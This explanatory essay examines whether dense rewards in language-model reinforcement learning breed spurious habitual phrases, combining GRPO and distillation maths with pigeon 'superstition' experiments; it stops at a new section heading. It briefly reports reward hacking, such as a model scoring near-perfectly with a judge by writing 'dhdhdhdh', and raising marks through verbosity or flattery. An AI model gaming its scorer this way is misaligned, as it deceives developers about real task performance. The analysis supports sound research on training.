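# Do dense intermediate rewards teach language models spurious rituals?

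## How reward reaches individual words during training

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then usually to imitate example conversations. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, a second model trained on human preferences, or a language model acting as a judge.

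A scorer can give one reward for a whole answer or score the separate steps and tokens within it. This choice affects how fast the model learns its task, and it can also affect whether training strengthens stock phrases and habits that nobody asked for. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner reported a similar effect in hungry pigeons, which took up turning, head-tossing and other routines when a clock delivered their food regardless of what they did. Whether finer-grained reward makes such habits more or less common in language models depends first on how reward reaches individual words.

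### From sampled answers to changed probabilities

At each position in an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers, and reinforcement learning works by comparing them. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) map this process onto the standard theory in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the finished answer is the trajectory. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

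Training seeks to raise the average reward of the answers the model samples, written J(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its probabilities. Nobody can list every possible answer in order to compute that average. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the gradient of J into another average over sampled answers, which a modest number of samples can estimate. The result is the policy gradient:

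$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, T is the length of the answer, y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is everything the model wrote before it, and 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts and sampled answers. π_θ(y_t | x, y_{<t}) is the probability the model gave that token. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction of parameter change that raises the token's log-probability fastest. A_t is the advantage, which is how much better the token scored than a baseline. Training makes the token more probable in that context if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

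The baseline reduces noise, since without it training would make even an answer that earned a mediocre reward more likely. It does not distort the result. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so a constant amount of credit given to whichever token the model samples cancels out on average.

### One score shared by every token

Most current methods are based on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, used a second network, comparable in size to the model, to estimate the reward each partial answer would lead to. GRPO removes that network and instead has the model write a group of answers to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. When the reward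 is for the whole answer, every token in that answer gets the same advantage.

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive the method from the formula above and note that if one correct step in the middle of an answer earned the reward, the irrelevant preamble gets as much credit as that step. They suggest that such training favours whole templates over the parts that make them work. This remains a conjecture, because their experiments measure the geometry of the gradients in one small model, not the model's phrasing.

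A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that four answers to a sum earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, in the form that Shen and colleagues give, is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose also that the first three answers open with "Great question, let's dive in", which has no bearing on the sum. The phrase collects +1, +1 and −1, a net push of +1, and the model becomes slightly more likely to open its next answers that way. (This treats the answers as equally long. The original formula divides each answer's update by its length, so the tokens of a long wrong answer lose less than those of a short one.)

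The push depended on which answer happened to lack the phrase. If a correct answer had lacked it, the three answers with the phrase would have contributed +1, −1 and −1, for a net push of −1. If the phrase has nothing to do with correctness, the two cases are equally likely, and the pushes cancel over many groups. Whole-answer reward then makes filler more likely in some updates and less likely in others, rather than steadily building it up. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's update into the part due to that token and the part due to all the others. When a token has little influence on the result, nearly all of its update comes from the other tokens, and in long answers that part can vary far more than the part due to the token itself.

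Further training does not always remove an accidentally rewarded phrase. Mishra and colleagues prove that the advantages within a group sum to zero, so a phrase that has spread to all four answers receives +1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to zero. Training might have removed the phrase by comparing answers with and without it, but that comparison is impossible once every answer contains it.

### Why developers want more scores

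The trouble with a shared score grows with the length of the answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions earned a result), puts a solution to a school-level mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents, models that work through a task over many turns with tools such as a web browser, routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call at the third turn, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A model may try several wrong approaches before reaching the right answer, he said, and training then reinforces those too.

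Whole-answer reward also gives no information when every answer in a group fails. Every advantage is then zero and learning stalls, which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes to the narrowness of a single score, not to reinforcement learning itself. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of writing it made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5% never learned it. They found that giving partial credit for coming closer could teach behaviour that a model had almost never produced before, provided that the partial credit was correct.

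Dense reward, which scores individual steps or tokens, addresses both complaints. *DeepSeekMath* already contained a version of it, using a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.5, −1 and +1, their tokens receive advantages of +0.5, 0 and +1. The bad middle step gets no penalty because a good step followed it, so even step scores do not completely isolate each step. Still, *DeepSeekMath* reports better results from step scores than from whole-answer reward on two mathematics benchmarks.

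Training can also score each token separately. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares rewarding only the whole answer to learning chess from wins and losses alone. It proposes instead that a stronger model, the teacher, grade every token the student writes. Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. A token gets about +0.7 if the teacher gives it probability 0.6 and the student 0.3, and about −2.3 if the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5. In an example about ice cubes in a frying pan, the student treated the question as plain arithmetic and overlooked the melting. The teacher penalized most heavily the tokens that began the misleading lines of thought. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

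Token-by-token teaching can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, who reached 67.6% on a competition mathematics test with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of token-by-token teaching from the same starting point. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, describes a pipeline that uses both kinds of reward in turn. Its developers trained specialist models with GRPO, then merged seven specialists into one model by scoring each token with the matching specialist's log-probability. They used no task rewards in the merging stage.

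In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen the solution or other feedback. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that this method and GRPO share one policy-gradient formula and differ only in what they use for A_t. The paper combines the two, using the checked answer to determine whether a token's probability goes up or down and the teacher to determine only by how much. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, likewise keep the sign and average of the whole-answer advantage and redistribute its weight among the tokens. They report gains over GRPO in all four settings they tried, but the best way to divide the credit is still unsettled.

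### Rituals and how a model could acquire them

A ritual here means a recurring pattern that training strengthened, that the designers did not value, and that can be removed without hurting performance on the task. A polite opening that the designers wanted is not a ritual, even if it is useless for arithmetic. An odd-looking line of working is not a ritual either if the model relies on it to reach the right result.

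A good removal test returns the model to the point just before the phrase, makes it write something else, lets it continue, and compares the results over many repetitions. Deleting the phrase from a finished answer is easier, but it shows only that the text reads as well without it. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the phrase may still have steered what came next. Zhang shows that regenerating the text in this way measures a real causal difference when the experimenter restores the same starting state and holds the rest of the procedure fixed. A log of texts and rewards alone may not be enough to tell even whether a given action helped or hurt.

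Training could produce a ritual in three ways. One is chance pairing, as in the four answers above, where reward followed the phrase only by coincidence.

A pattern can also become more common as a by-product of a useful behaviour. Suppose a model tends to write "Let me be careful here" before checking its working. Checking leads to more correct answers, so training makes checking more common, and the sentence becomes more common with it. Reward regularly follows the sentence, and not by chance, but checking would work just as well without it. The sentence can become more common this way even if it receives no net credit of its own.

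Scorer bias occurs when the scorer gives higher marks to a pattern its designers did not mean to reward. Karpathy described an extreme case to Patel, in which a language model judged solutions to math problems and the reward suddenly became almost perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge happened to give full marks. Milder versions are easier to miss. Shen and colleagues list verbosity and flattery among the ways to raise a language-model judge's marks. A teacher that grades tokens poses the same risk, because it gives higher marks to whatever it would have been likely to write, including any verbal habits it has.

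Only chance pairing is superstition in Skinner's sense. His pigeons behaved as if their movements brought the food, when it "would appear as often if the pigeon did nothing". Removing the nonsense string lowers the reward, so the model has learned correctly what the scorer rewards, and the mistake is in the scorer. The reward would come without a by-product, as it would without the pigeons' movements, but the by-product's pairing with reward is reliable and has a cause.

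Scoring the same answer with and without the pattern can expose scorer bias, because the pattern itself changes the mark only if the scorer is biased. Repeating the training helps identify habits that arose by chance, which should differ from run to run, while a biased scorer should keep producing the same habit. Skinner reasoned similarly when he took the variety of routines among his birds as a sign that nothing in the situation had selected any particular one. This second check is weaker because separate runs usually start from the same model, and Clay and colleagues note that answers a model already favours come up more often and so collect more reward by chance.

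A developer deciding how finely to reward faces a tradeoff between crediting incidental words and adding scores that can be wrong. A program that compares the final answer with the correct one is hard to fool, but in a solution of 20,000 tokens its single score credits thousands of incidental words along with the few that mattered. Dense reward can withhold credit from those words, but it requires many more scores, and there is seldom an answer key for half-finished work, so the scores usually come from another model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that process reward models often do better than whole-answer models at choosing among candidate solutions, but that their advantage is less clear when they supply the reward for training. In training, their noisier scores can lead to severe reward hacking, in which the model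 raises its score without doing the task better.

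## Pigeons fed by a clock

Skinner's pigeon experiment is the standard example of chance pairing, and people who suspect language models of superstition usually have it in mind. Later researchers who repeated it agree that birds fed by a clock fall into odd routines, but most reject Skinner's explanation of them. Their reasons are also useful for studying language models because they show how to tell an accidental habit from one the learner was already disposed to form.

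### Skinner's eight birds

Skinner kept each pigeon at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds and held it there for five, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed routines so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One bird made two or three counter-clockwise turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. Skinner had seen little or none of this behavior before the regular feeding began. The other two birds formed no clear habit.

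Skinner followed one bird for much longer, feeding it once a minute. Its habit began as a sharp movement of the head to the left. The movement grew more energetic until the whole body turned with it, and then the bird added a step or two. After many hours it was making a well-defined hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner put it on a drum that recorded each hop. After eating, the bird would wait 10 to 20 seconds and then hop rapidly until the food came again.

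When Skinner switched the clock off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. He restarted the clock, and the hopping returned within a few feeds. He let the hopping die out a second time and restarted the clock again, but this time the bird began walking around the cage and never went back to hopping. Skinner's argument relies on this change, because a habit formed by accident need not be the same the second time.

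The evidence is thin by modern standards. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists details missing from the original report, including the number of sessions, how Skinner identified each response and how close in time each routine came to the food. Skinner mechanically measured only the hopping bird's behaviour.

### How an accident could become a habit

Skinner assumed that a reward strengthens whatever behaviour comes just before it, and that only order and closeness in time matter. Suppose the hopper appears while a bird is turning. The bird then turns more often, so it is more likely to be turning at the next feed, which strengthens turning further. The bird also makes many turns that no food follows, and these weaken the behaviour, a process called extinction. A habit forms if food happens to follow another turn before extinction has undone the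 effect of the last reward.

Skinner expected short intervals to work best. Two seconds after a meal, pigeons all behave much alike, standing near the hopper and looking at the place where it disappeared. After ten seconds, they are scattered about the cage doing many different things. So if food returns quickly, it is likely to arrive while the bird is doing what it was doing last time. A long interval also leaves time for more unrewarded repetitions. In his cages, fifteen seconds was very effective and one minute much less so, although a bird with an established habit kept it up when he stretched the interval to two minutes.

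A small model shows what the feedback can do by itself. Let p be the share of its time that a bird spends turning, so that the clock catches it turning with probability p. When that happens, the share moves a fraction α of the way toward 1. When the clock catches the bird doing something else, the share moves the same fraction of the way toward 0. The average change per feed is

$$p \cdot \alpha(1-p) \; - \; (1-p)\cdot \alpha p \; = \; 0$$

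So turning gains nothing on average, and yet nearly every bird ends up with a habit. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.2, one lucky feed lifts the share to 0.28 and a second lifts it to 0.42. The share keeps wandering until turning has either taken over or disappeared. Because the average change is zero, turning must win in about 10% of the birds that start out turning 10% of the time. (The model ignores extinction between feeds, which would slow all of this down.)

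The incidental phrases in a language model's answers are in a similar position. Under whole-answer reward, the updates to these phrases cancel only on average, so their frequency can still drift in a single training run. Small steps limit this drift. In the pigeon model, making α ten times smaller makes the same drift take roughly a hundred times as many feeds.

Skinner conceded a point that his critics later built on. He wrote that pigeons behave fairly uniformly after a meal, so feeding them every 15 seconds in effect selects from the limited set of things they often do 15 seconds after eating.

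### What the birds did just before the food

The result was easy to reproduce and the explanation seemed natural, so for two decades few people looked at the situation closely. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) did so in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, using six pigeons. Four received food regardless of what they did, either exactly every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged about 8 seconds and ranged from 3 to 21. The other two, which served as a comparison, had to peck a lit disc to get food. Each daily session lasted for 64 feeds, and some birds went through more than 100 sessions. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, and these records were used to calculate the probability of each one in every second after a feed.

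The birds developed a pattern that Skinner could not have seen from his counts. Just after a feed, they did things such as walking in quarter circles, flapping their wings, pecking the floor or running their beaks along the ceiling. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities. Later in the interval, each bird switched to a single behaviour, its terminal response, and kept at it until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, the switch came about 6 to 8 seconds after the last feed.

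The terminal response was nearly always pecking at the wall around the hopper. All four birds ended up doing this on the fixed schedule, and three did on the variable schedule. The fourth, Bird 29, held its head in the hopper on the variable schedule and switched to pecking some sessions after its schedule became fixed.

The way the pecking began is much harder to explain by chance pairing than the agreement among the four birds, which could be a coincidence or a result of Skinner's limited set of likely actions. In the early sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the hopper, so food came during that behaviour more often than during any other. By Skinner's reasoning it should have become the habit, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. Steele describes Bird 49, which spent over 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the hopper for seven sessions,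 or some 400 pairings with food. In the eighth session the bird began pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session, and it never adopted another terminal response. Chance pairing can make a common behaviour more common, but it doesn't explain how a behaviour with no pairings could replace one with hundreds.

Staddon and Simmelhag proposed a Pavlovian explanation for the pecking instead. A signal that reliably comes before food begins to trigger food-related behaviour, which in pigeons includes pecking. Here the signal was the time since the last meal. They could cite recent experiments in which pigeons pecked at a disc simply because it lit up a few seconds before each feed. The birds kept pecking even when a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food, so reward for pecking cannot have been the reason.

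Their variable schedule gave a further clue that the behaviour followed the odds of food. It happened to contain no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds without food would get none until 21 seconds. Two birds reduced their terminal response during that gap, and one of them briefly went back to circling.

They did not think the Pavlovian account explained everything. Bird 29 was a partial exception, other laboratories had seen other habits last for long periods, and it was unclear why a pigeon should peck at a wall and not at the hopper. But they had also found that the interim activities varied more from bird to bird than the terminal response did. The birds differed most in the part of the interval furthest from food, when chance pairing with food was least likely. The variety that impressed Skinner may therefore have had little to do with what a bird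 happened to be doing when food arrived.

### Four attempts to give chance pairing its chance

Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), reused Skinner's 15-second interval in nine experiments, most with four birds. They chose a large chamber so that a bird's position would show what it was attending to. In the first experiment, all four birds did nearly the same thing within two sessions. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then returned to the hopper wall for the rest of the interval. There they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched at it, bobbed their heads and swung their necks.

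None of the birds pecked the wall. This counted against Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation, so Timberlake and Lucas ran several experiments to look for pecking. When they trained four birds for 50 sessions, two started pecking, one around session 20 and the other around session 45, though both still did other things at the wall more often. In another breed, one bird of four pecked persistently. Pecking seemed to be an optional part of a larger pattern of food-seeking behaviour.

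Four of the other experiments tested chance pairing directly. In one, Timberlake and Lucas trained two birds to turn and two to peck the wall before starting the timed feeding. The trained movement was then by far the most likely to be happening when food arrived, and under the small model above it should usually have become the dominant behaviour. Instead, it declined quickly in all four birds and the shared wall behaviour replaced it, although the birds trained to turn kept moving about more than the others.

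They also repeated Skinner's test of stopping the food and starting it again. After 12 sessions without food, their birds stood motionless. When feeding resumed, all four returned to their earlier wall behaviour, whereas Skinner's one bird had developed a new habit.

If accidental rewards were maintaining the wall behaviour, deliberately rewarding it should have strengthened it. Timberlake and Lucas delivered food as soon as a bird had stayed near the hopper for three seconds, and saw no consistent increase. They then reversed the rule with untrained birds, withholding food whenever a bird was near the hopper. All four still began by stepping and bobbing at the wall. One continued, while the other three gradually did it less and began standing off to one side or circling, both of which had appeared in earlier experiments. Reward therefore had some influence, but it shifted the birds among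 a few behaviours they already had and did not create new ones.

In the last experiment, Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds now mostly walked around it with their heads down, much as pigeons do when looking for scattered grain. The other two still spent time at a wall. Timberlake and Lucas say they don't know what the wall behaviour is for, but their best guess is that it includes parts of the begging that young pigeons do to get fed.

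They also considered a compromise, in which food brings out the behaviour and accidental rewards then shape it. In that case the birds should behave alike at first and differ more over time. They had the impression that, if anything, behaviour was more varied at the start and became more alike, but they did not measure this precisely.

Fernandez and Timberlake (2020), in *Superstition revisited*, ran four experiments on birds fed by the clock, first comparing male with female pigeons and then observing roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. They found no habits peculiar to individuals in any group, and each kind of bird showed the foraging behaviour typical of its species. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, recount that the doves behaved much like pigeons, while the chickens almost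 exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor. Chance pairings of food with random movements would not be expected to produce such differences between species.

### The case for chance pairing

Skinner's account is still treated as settled fact. For instance, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) base a theory of free will on it in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, and assume that food delivered by a clock strengthens whichever action came just before it. There is respectable evidence for this view, though most of it concerns how a habit lasts once it exists.

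The usual method is to train a response with real rewards, then deliver the rewards regardless of the response. *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) describes an experiment by Richard Herrnstein and William Morse in which a pigeon learned to peck a disc for food at 11-second intervals. After nine sessions, the food came every 11 seconds whether or not the bird pecked. Over 21 more sessions, the rate of pecking fell only slightly. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) cites later studies in which three earned rewards were enough to keep a bird responding after the rewards no longer depended on its response.

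Ingvarsson and Fernandez are not persuaded, because in many experiments of this type pecking declined once the food came free, often to almost nothing. Where pecking lasted, the pigeons often had a lit disc or coloured light that had regularly come before food, and such a light can make a pigeon peck even when pecking is never rewarded. Timberlake and Lucas add that pecking a bright target is close to natural feeding, so its persistence is little evidence about arbitrary habits.

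*Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior* (Eldridge, Pear and colleagues, 1988) avoids most of these objections and seems to me the best evidence on this side. A computer tracked the heads of three pigeons 30 times a second. Under clock feeding, the birds developed the familiar wall behaviour. The experimenters then taught each bird, by rewarding closer and closer approximations, to raise its head into an invisible sphere three centimetres across near the back of the chamber. No bird had done this before. When clock feeding resumed, the birds went back to the wall, but they also kept heading toward the sphere after each meal and returned in time for the next one. Two of the three did so consistently after 20 and 33 sessions in which the trip had no effect on feeding.

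Eldridge and colleagues interpret the trip as part of a superstitious chain, in which the food that follows the wall behaviour also sustains whatever regularly comes before it. They also point out that waiting at the wall has a use, because a bird beside the hopper reaches the food sooner and can eat for more of the five seconds. Some of the behaviour these pigeons share is therefore practical, and only the bumping and bobbing look like ritual. However, the trip to the sphere began with deliberate reward, so the experiment shows that a useless habit can survive but leaves open whether accident alone could have started one.

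Chance pairing also requires a bird to mistake free food for earned food, and pigeons have some ability to tell the difference. Gomes-Ng and colleagues gave six pigeons two keys for reporting whether their own peck had caused an event. The birds were most accurate when the event was a light going out and least accurate when it was food, so Skinner used the reward most likely to confuse them. People do not seem to be easily fooled either. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a study in which 20 students had three levers and received rewards on a timer. Only three of the students developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

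### An irrelevant light

In 1957 Morse and Skinner described a second kind of superstition, in which an animal responds to a signal that is only accidentally linked to reward. As Cuellar recounts it, they trained a pigeon to peck an orange disc for food that came at irregular intervals, averaging 30 minutes. For four minutes in each hour the disc turned blue. Although the colour had no bearing on the food, it came to control the pecking, which sped up during blue in some cases and slowed down in others. Morse and Skinner called these effects positive and negative sensory superstitions, in passages that the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41* (2024) reprints.

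This could easily happen. When food comes every 30 minutes, a four-minute blue period includes it about one time in seven or eight. Ten blue periods in a row would pass without food about a quarter of the time, and a bird with that experience has some reason to treat blue as a bad sign. A bird fed a couple of times during blue early on would learn the opposite.

Cuellar repeated the experiment with two pigeons, more frequent food and a red light. Each bird pecked faster during the light at some times and slower at others. The direction of the change was fairly stable in one bird and went back and forth in the other, which is roughly what accidental causes should produce. Cuellar suspected that the slowing began as a reaction to the light and that chance rewards then kept it going. Ingvarsson and Fernandez again object that a light paired with food can bring out pecking by itself. But the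 light in these experiments was paired with food only by chance, so any pecking it brought out would still come from an accidental pairing.

A language model could pick up a habit of this sort, because training adjusts each token's probability in the context of a particular prompt. For example, a phrase might become common only in answers about cooking because a few cooking answers containing it happened to score well. Someone who counted the phrase across all topics could miss the increase.

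### Comparing habits across individuals

Skinner took the variety in his pigeons' behavior as a sign that it had arisen by accident. His critics applied the same reasoning to their own pigeons, which behaved alike, and took this as a sign that the birds already had the tendency before the experiment or that something in their shared situation had produced it.

The test depends on what counts as the same habit. Timberlake and Lucas saw nearly all of Skinner's routines in their own birds, but as parts of one shared pattern, with some birds scratching more and others swinging their necks more. Recording single movements will show individual quirks in those birds, while recording where they face and when will show a common behaviour. Similarly, if a model from one training run overuses "let me double-check" and a model from another overuses "let me verify that", they have different habits if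 we count phrases but the same habit if we count announced checks.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when one behaviour is dominant from the start. Herrnstein suggested, in Cuellar's summary, that accidental rewards only accentuate what pigeons already do most. In the small model, a movement that fills 90% of a bird's time at first ends up dominant in 90% of birds, so all six birds will agree more than half the time by chance alone. Repeated training runs from one language model can agree for the same reason.

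Changing the conditions distinguishes between the explanations better than testing more birds. Timberlake and Lucas changed the starting frequencies of behaviours by training birds to turn, but the wall behaviour still became dominant, which counts against luck as the explanation. Moving the hopper to the floor changed the habit in some birds, so the surroundings also mattered. Fernandez and Timberlake tested different species on the same feeding schedule and got different behaviour, which points to tendencies the animal already has.

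Each of these has a counterpart in language-model training. A developer can run the same scorer on a different starting model, or a different scorer on the same model, and see whether the habit changes with the model or with the scorer. The developer can also make a competing phrase common before the rewards begin. If the model still settles on the original phrase in run after run, the habit is unlikely to be an accident.

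## Animals and students rewarded for sequences of actions

A language model's reward usually depends on what it writes, whereas Skinner fed his pigeons at fixed intervals regardless of what they did. Language models are therefore more like animals or people who must perform a sequence of actions to earn a reward. These learners may also perform unnecessary actions, and the reward can strengthen those along with the necessary ones.

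### Shaping and the click

A trainer who wants a dog to spin in a full circle could wait a long time for it to do so on its own. Shaping avoids this wait by rewarding steps toward the full spin. The trainer first rewards any glance to the left, then only a step to the left, then only a quarter turn, and so on up to the full circle. Programmers have borrowed this method to train computer agents.

Food takes time to deliver, so the dog may have finished turning and sat down before it eats. The trainer therefore follows a click or a flash of light with food many times, until the signal becomes a reward by itself, called a conditioned reinforcer. The trainer can then click within a fraction of a second of the right movement, and the click bridges the seconds until the food arrives. Animals can also learn from delayed food without such signals, although psychologists of the 1940s concluded that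 they could not, as Williams (1996) recounts in *Response acquisition with delayed reinforcement in the presence of an irrelevant operandum*. In a 1993 experiment by Critchfield and Lattal, rats had to break a light beam high up at the back of the cage, and food came only after 30 seconds without another break. The rats learned to break the beam whether or not a tone marked each correct movement, though the tone helped.

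Even a well-timed click can strengthen behavior the trainer didn't mean to reward. If the dog happens to lift its tail during the first few turns, the click strengthens tail-lifting as well as turning. This chance pairing should fade as the dog earns clicks with its tail down. A trainer who always clicks half a second late creates a more persistent problem. By then the dog has begun to look round for its food, so it does this just before every click, even though the click doesn't depend on looking round.

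An animal may also keep performing early approximations after they are no longer needed. A dog that first earned food for glancing left may keep making an exaggerated glance before each turn, because the trainer now requires more turning but does nothing to discourage glancing. Raising the standard removes only the movements that interfere with the next step. The trainer must also make a new judgement at each stage, which can introduce scorer bias. A trainer who mistakes a toss of the head for the start of a turn, for example, rewards the toss directly.

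### A button that never paid

Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave college students two buttons to press for points. Only the first button earned points. A timer made a point available at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds, and the next press on that button collected it. Most of the students kept pressing the second button too, and many came to believe that the first worked only after a certain number of presses on the second.

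Their belief was wrong, but the schedule made it easy to acquire. Suppose that a student presses once a second and that the timer is equally likely to make a point available at any moment. While the student stays on the working button, each press has about a 3% chance of collecting a point. After five presses on the useless button, six seconds have passed since the last chance to collect, so the first press back on the working button succeeds about 18% of the time. Switching away and back therefore makes the next press more likely to earn a point. But the student would do as well by waiting five seconds without pressing anything, and would collect slightly more points by never leaving the working button.

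The useless presses therefore fall between chance pairing and a by-product. What a student does during the absence is arbitrary, but once it becomes a habit, reward follows it regularly and for a reason.

To break the connection, Catania and Cutts introduced a changeover delay. For a set time after a student switched from the useless button to the rewarded one, presses on the rewarded button earned no points. The useless presses therefore no longer came just before a reward, which reduced or eliminated them. Experimenters who offer animals two rewarded options also use a changeover delay. They assume that without it, a reward for one option would also strengthen the switch that came before (Bosch, 1983, *Effects of the Changeover Delay on Interchangeover Responding in Concurrent Schedules*).

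With the delay, however, a student who changes buttons every few seconds also forfeits most of the time in which points can be collected, so the useless presses may have declined because they now lost students points. Catania and Cutts still found some complex superstitions in other students who had worked with the delay from the start. Perhaps those students had learned a longer routine, in which they made a run of useless presses and then pressed the point-earning button until after the delay had ended.

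Ingvarsson and Fernandez doubt that reward explains the useless presses. They say the experiment assumes that it does, and that the change in the rules could have altered the students' behaviour in other ways. They also worry more generally about experiments on people, because people make up rules to explain a coincidence and then follow them. In one study they review, people had to keep the word "bad" off a screen, although nothing they did had any effect. They felt more confident of their control when the word appeared every six minutes than when it appeared every six seconds, because the rarer event gave them fewer chances to find out that they were wrong.

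In the step-by-step version of *DeepSeekMath*'s training, each token's advantage includes the scores of all later steps. A stock sentence that comes just before a good step therefore gets credit for that step, much as the useless button presses were followed by the point. Scoring the steps separately would not have the same effect as a changeover delay unless the training program also kept later scores from counting toward the sentence's advantage.

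### Whether a longer wait strengthens other behaviour

Skinner wrote in 1953, in a passage that Williams quotes, that "the reinforcement which develops skill must be immediate". Delay should matter if a reward mostly strengthens what came just before it. Suppose its effect halves with every five seconds between the action and the food. A lever press ten seconds before the food then gets a quarter of the full effect, while a sniff at the corner one second before the food gets 87%. The press has the advantage of coming before every meal, whereas the rat may do something different in each gap. But any activity that happens one second before more than about 29% of meals would gain more from the food overall than the press did.

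Animals cope with delay better than this suggests. Williams describes experiments by Lattal and Gleeson (1990) in which rats and pigeons learned a new response even though food came 5 to 30 seconds later, with no signal in between. Any response during the wait restarted it, so the animals never got food immediately after responding, and chance pairing of the response with food cannot explain the result. In a similar study, Wilkenfield and colleagues (1992) found that rats with delays of up to 16 seconds mostly learned about as quickly as rats that got food at once. The exceptions were rats with delays of 16 and 32 seconds that restarted with each press.

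These experiments show that the useful response survives a delay. To find out whether delay also increases useless responses, an experimenter has to record them. Cardinal and Cheung (2005) did so in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, a study of a brain region involved in learning from reward. They gave each rat two levers. Pressing one delivered a food pellet after 0, 10 or 20 seconds, and pressing the other did nothing. Among the 24 rats with undamaged brains, eight at each delay, delay slowed learning on the working lever and lowered their final rate of pressing it. Presses on the useless lever rose slightly but unevenly with delay. The 10-second group pressed it reliably more than the group with no delay, but the 20-second group did not. All the groups came to prefer the working lever.

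Counting presses on a useless lever misses other habits a rat might form during the gap, such as grooming or sniffing. Ingvarsson and Fernandez criticise much of the superstition research for the same reason, and say that experimenters need to record many kinds of behaviour at once. Food can also prompt hungry rats to press a lever without rewarding the pressing, so the small rise in presses on the useless lever could have more than one cause.

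The clearest sign that delay leads to ritual comes from people. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024) describes an experiment by Rudski (2000) in which a longer gap between action and outcome made it harder for people to tell whether they had any influence. They also began to repeat the same pattern of responses on every trial, although the outcome did not require it. In their own experiment, Gomes-Ng and colleagues asked 371 students whether their click had caused a gain, a loss or no change in points. The students soon answered correctly about 80% of the time, but when they were wrong, they tended to say that their click had caused the outcome, especially after a gain.

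A short gap between an action and a reward can also mislead an animal. In Peter Killeen's original version of the test used by Gomes-Ng and colleagues, pigeons reported whether they had caused an event. They were right on 80% to 90% of trials, but the more recently they had pecked, the more likely they were to report that they had caused it. Quick feedback thus narrows the set of actions that could have earned the reward, but makes a coincidence within that set easier to mistake for the cause.

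The delay before reward does not itself matter for a language model, because whole-answer reward credits early and late tokens alike. A rat's sniff can gain more than its lever press because it comes closer to the food, but a model's later tokens have no such advantage. In both rats and models, however, many unrelated actions can collect credit alongside the useful one. Dense reward can reduce the number of these actions, and the animal evidence modestly supports the idea that this would reduce rituals. It does not support the idea that fast but misplaced feedback would reduce them.

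### Seventy sequences that earned food

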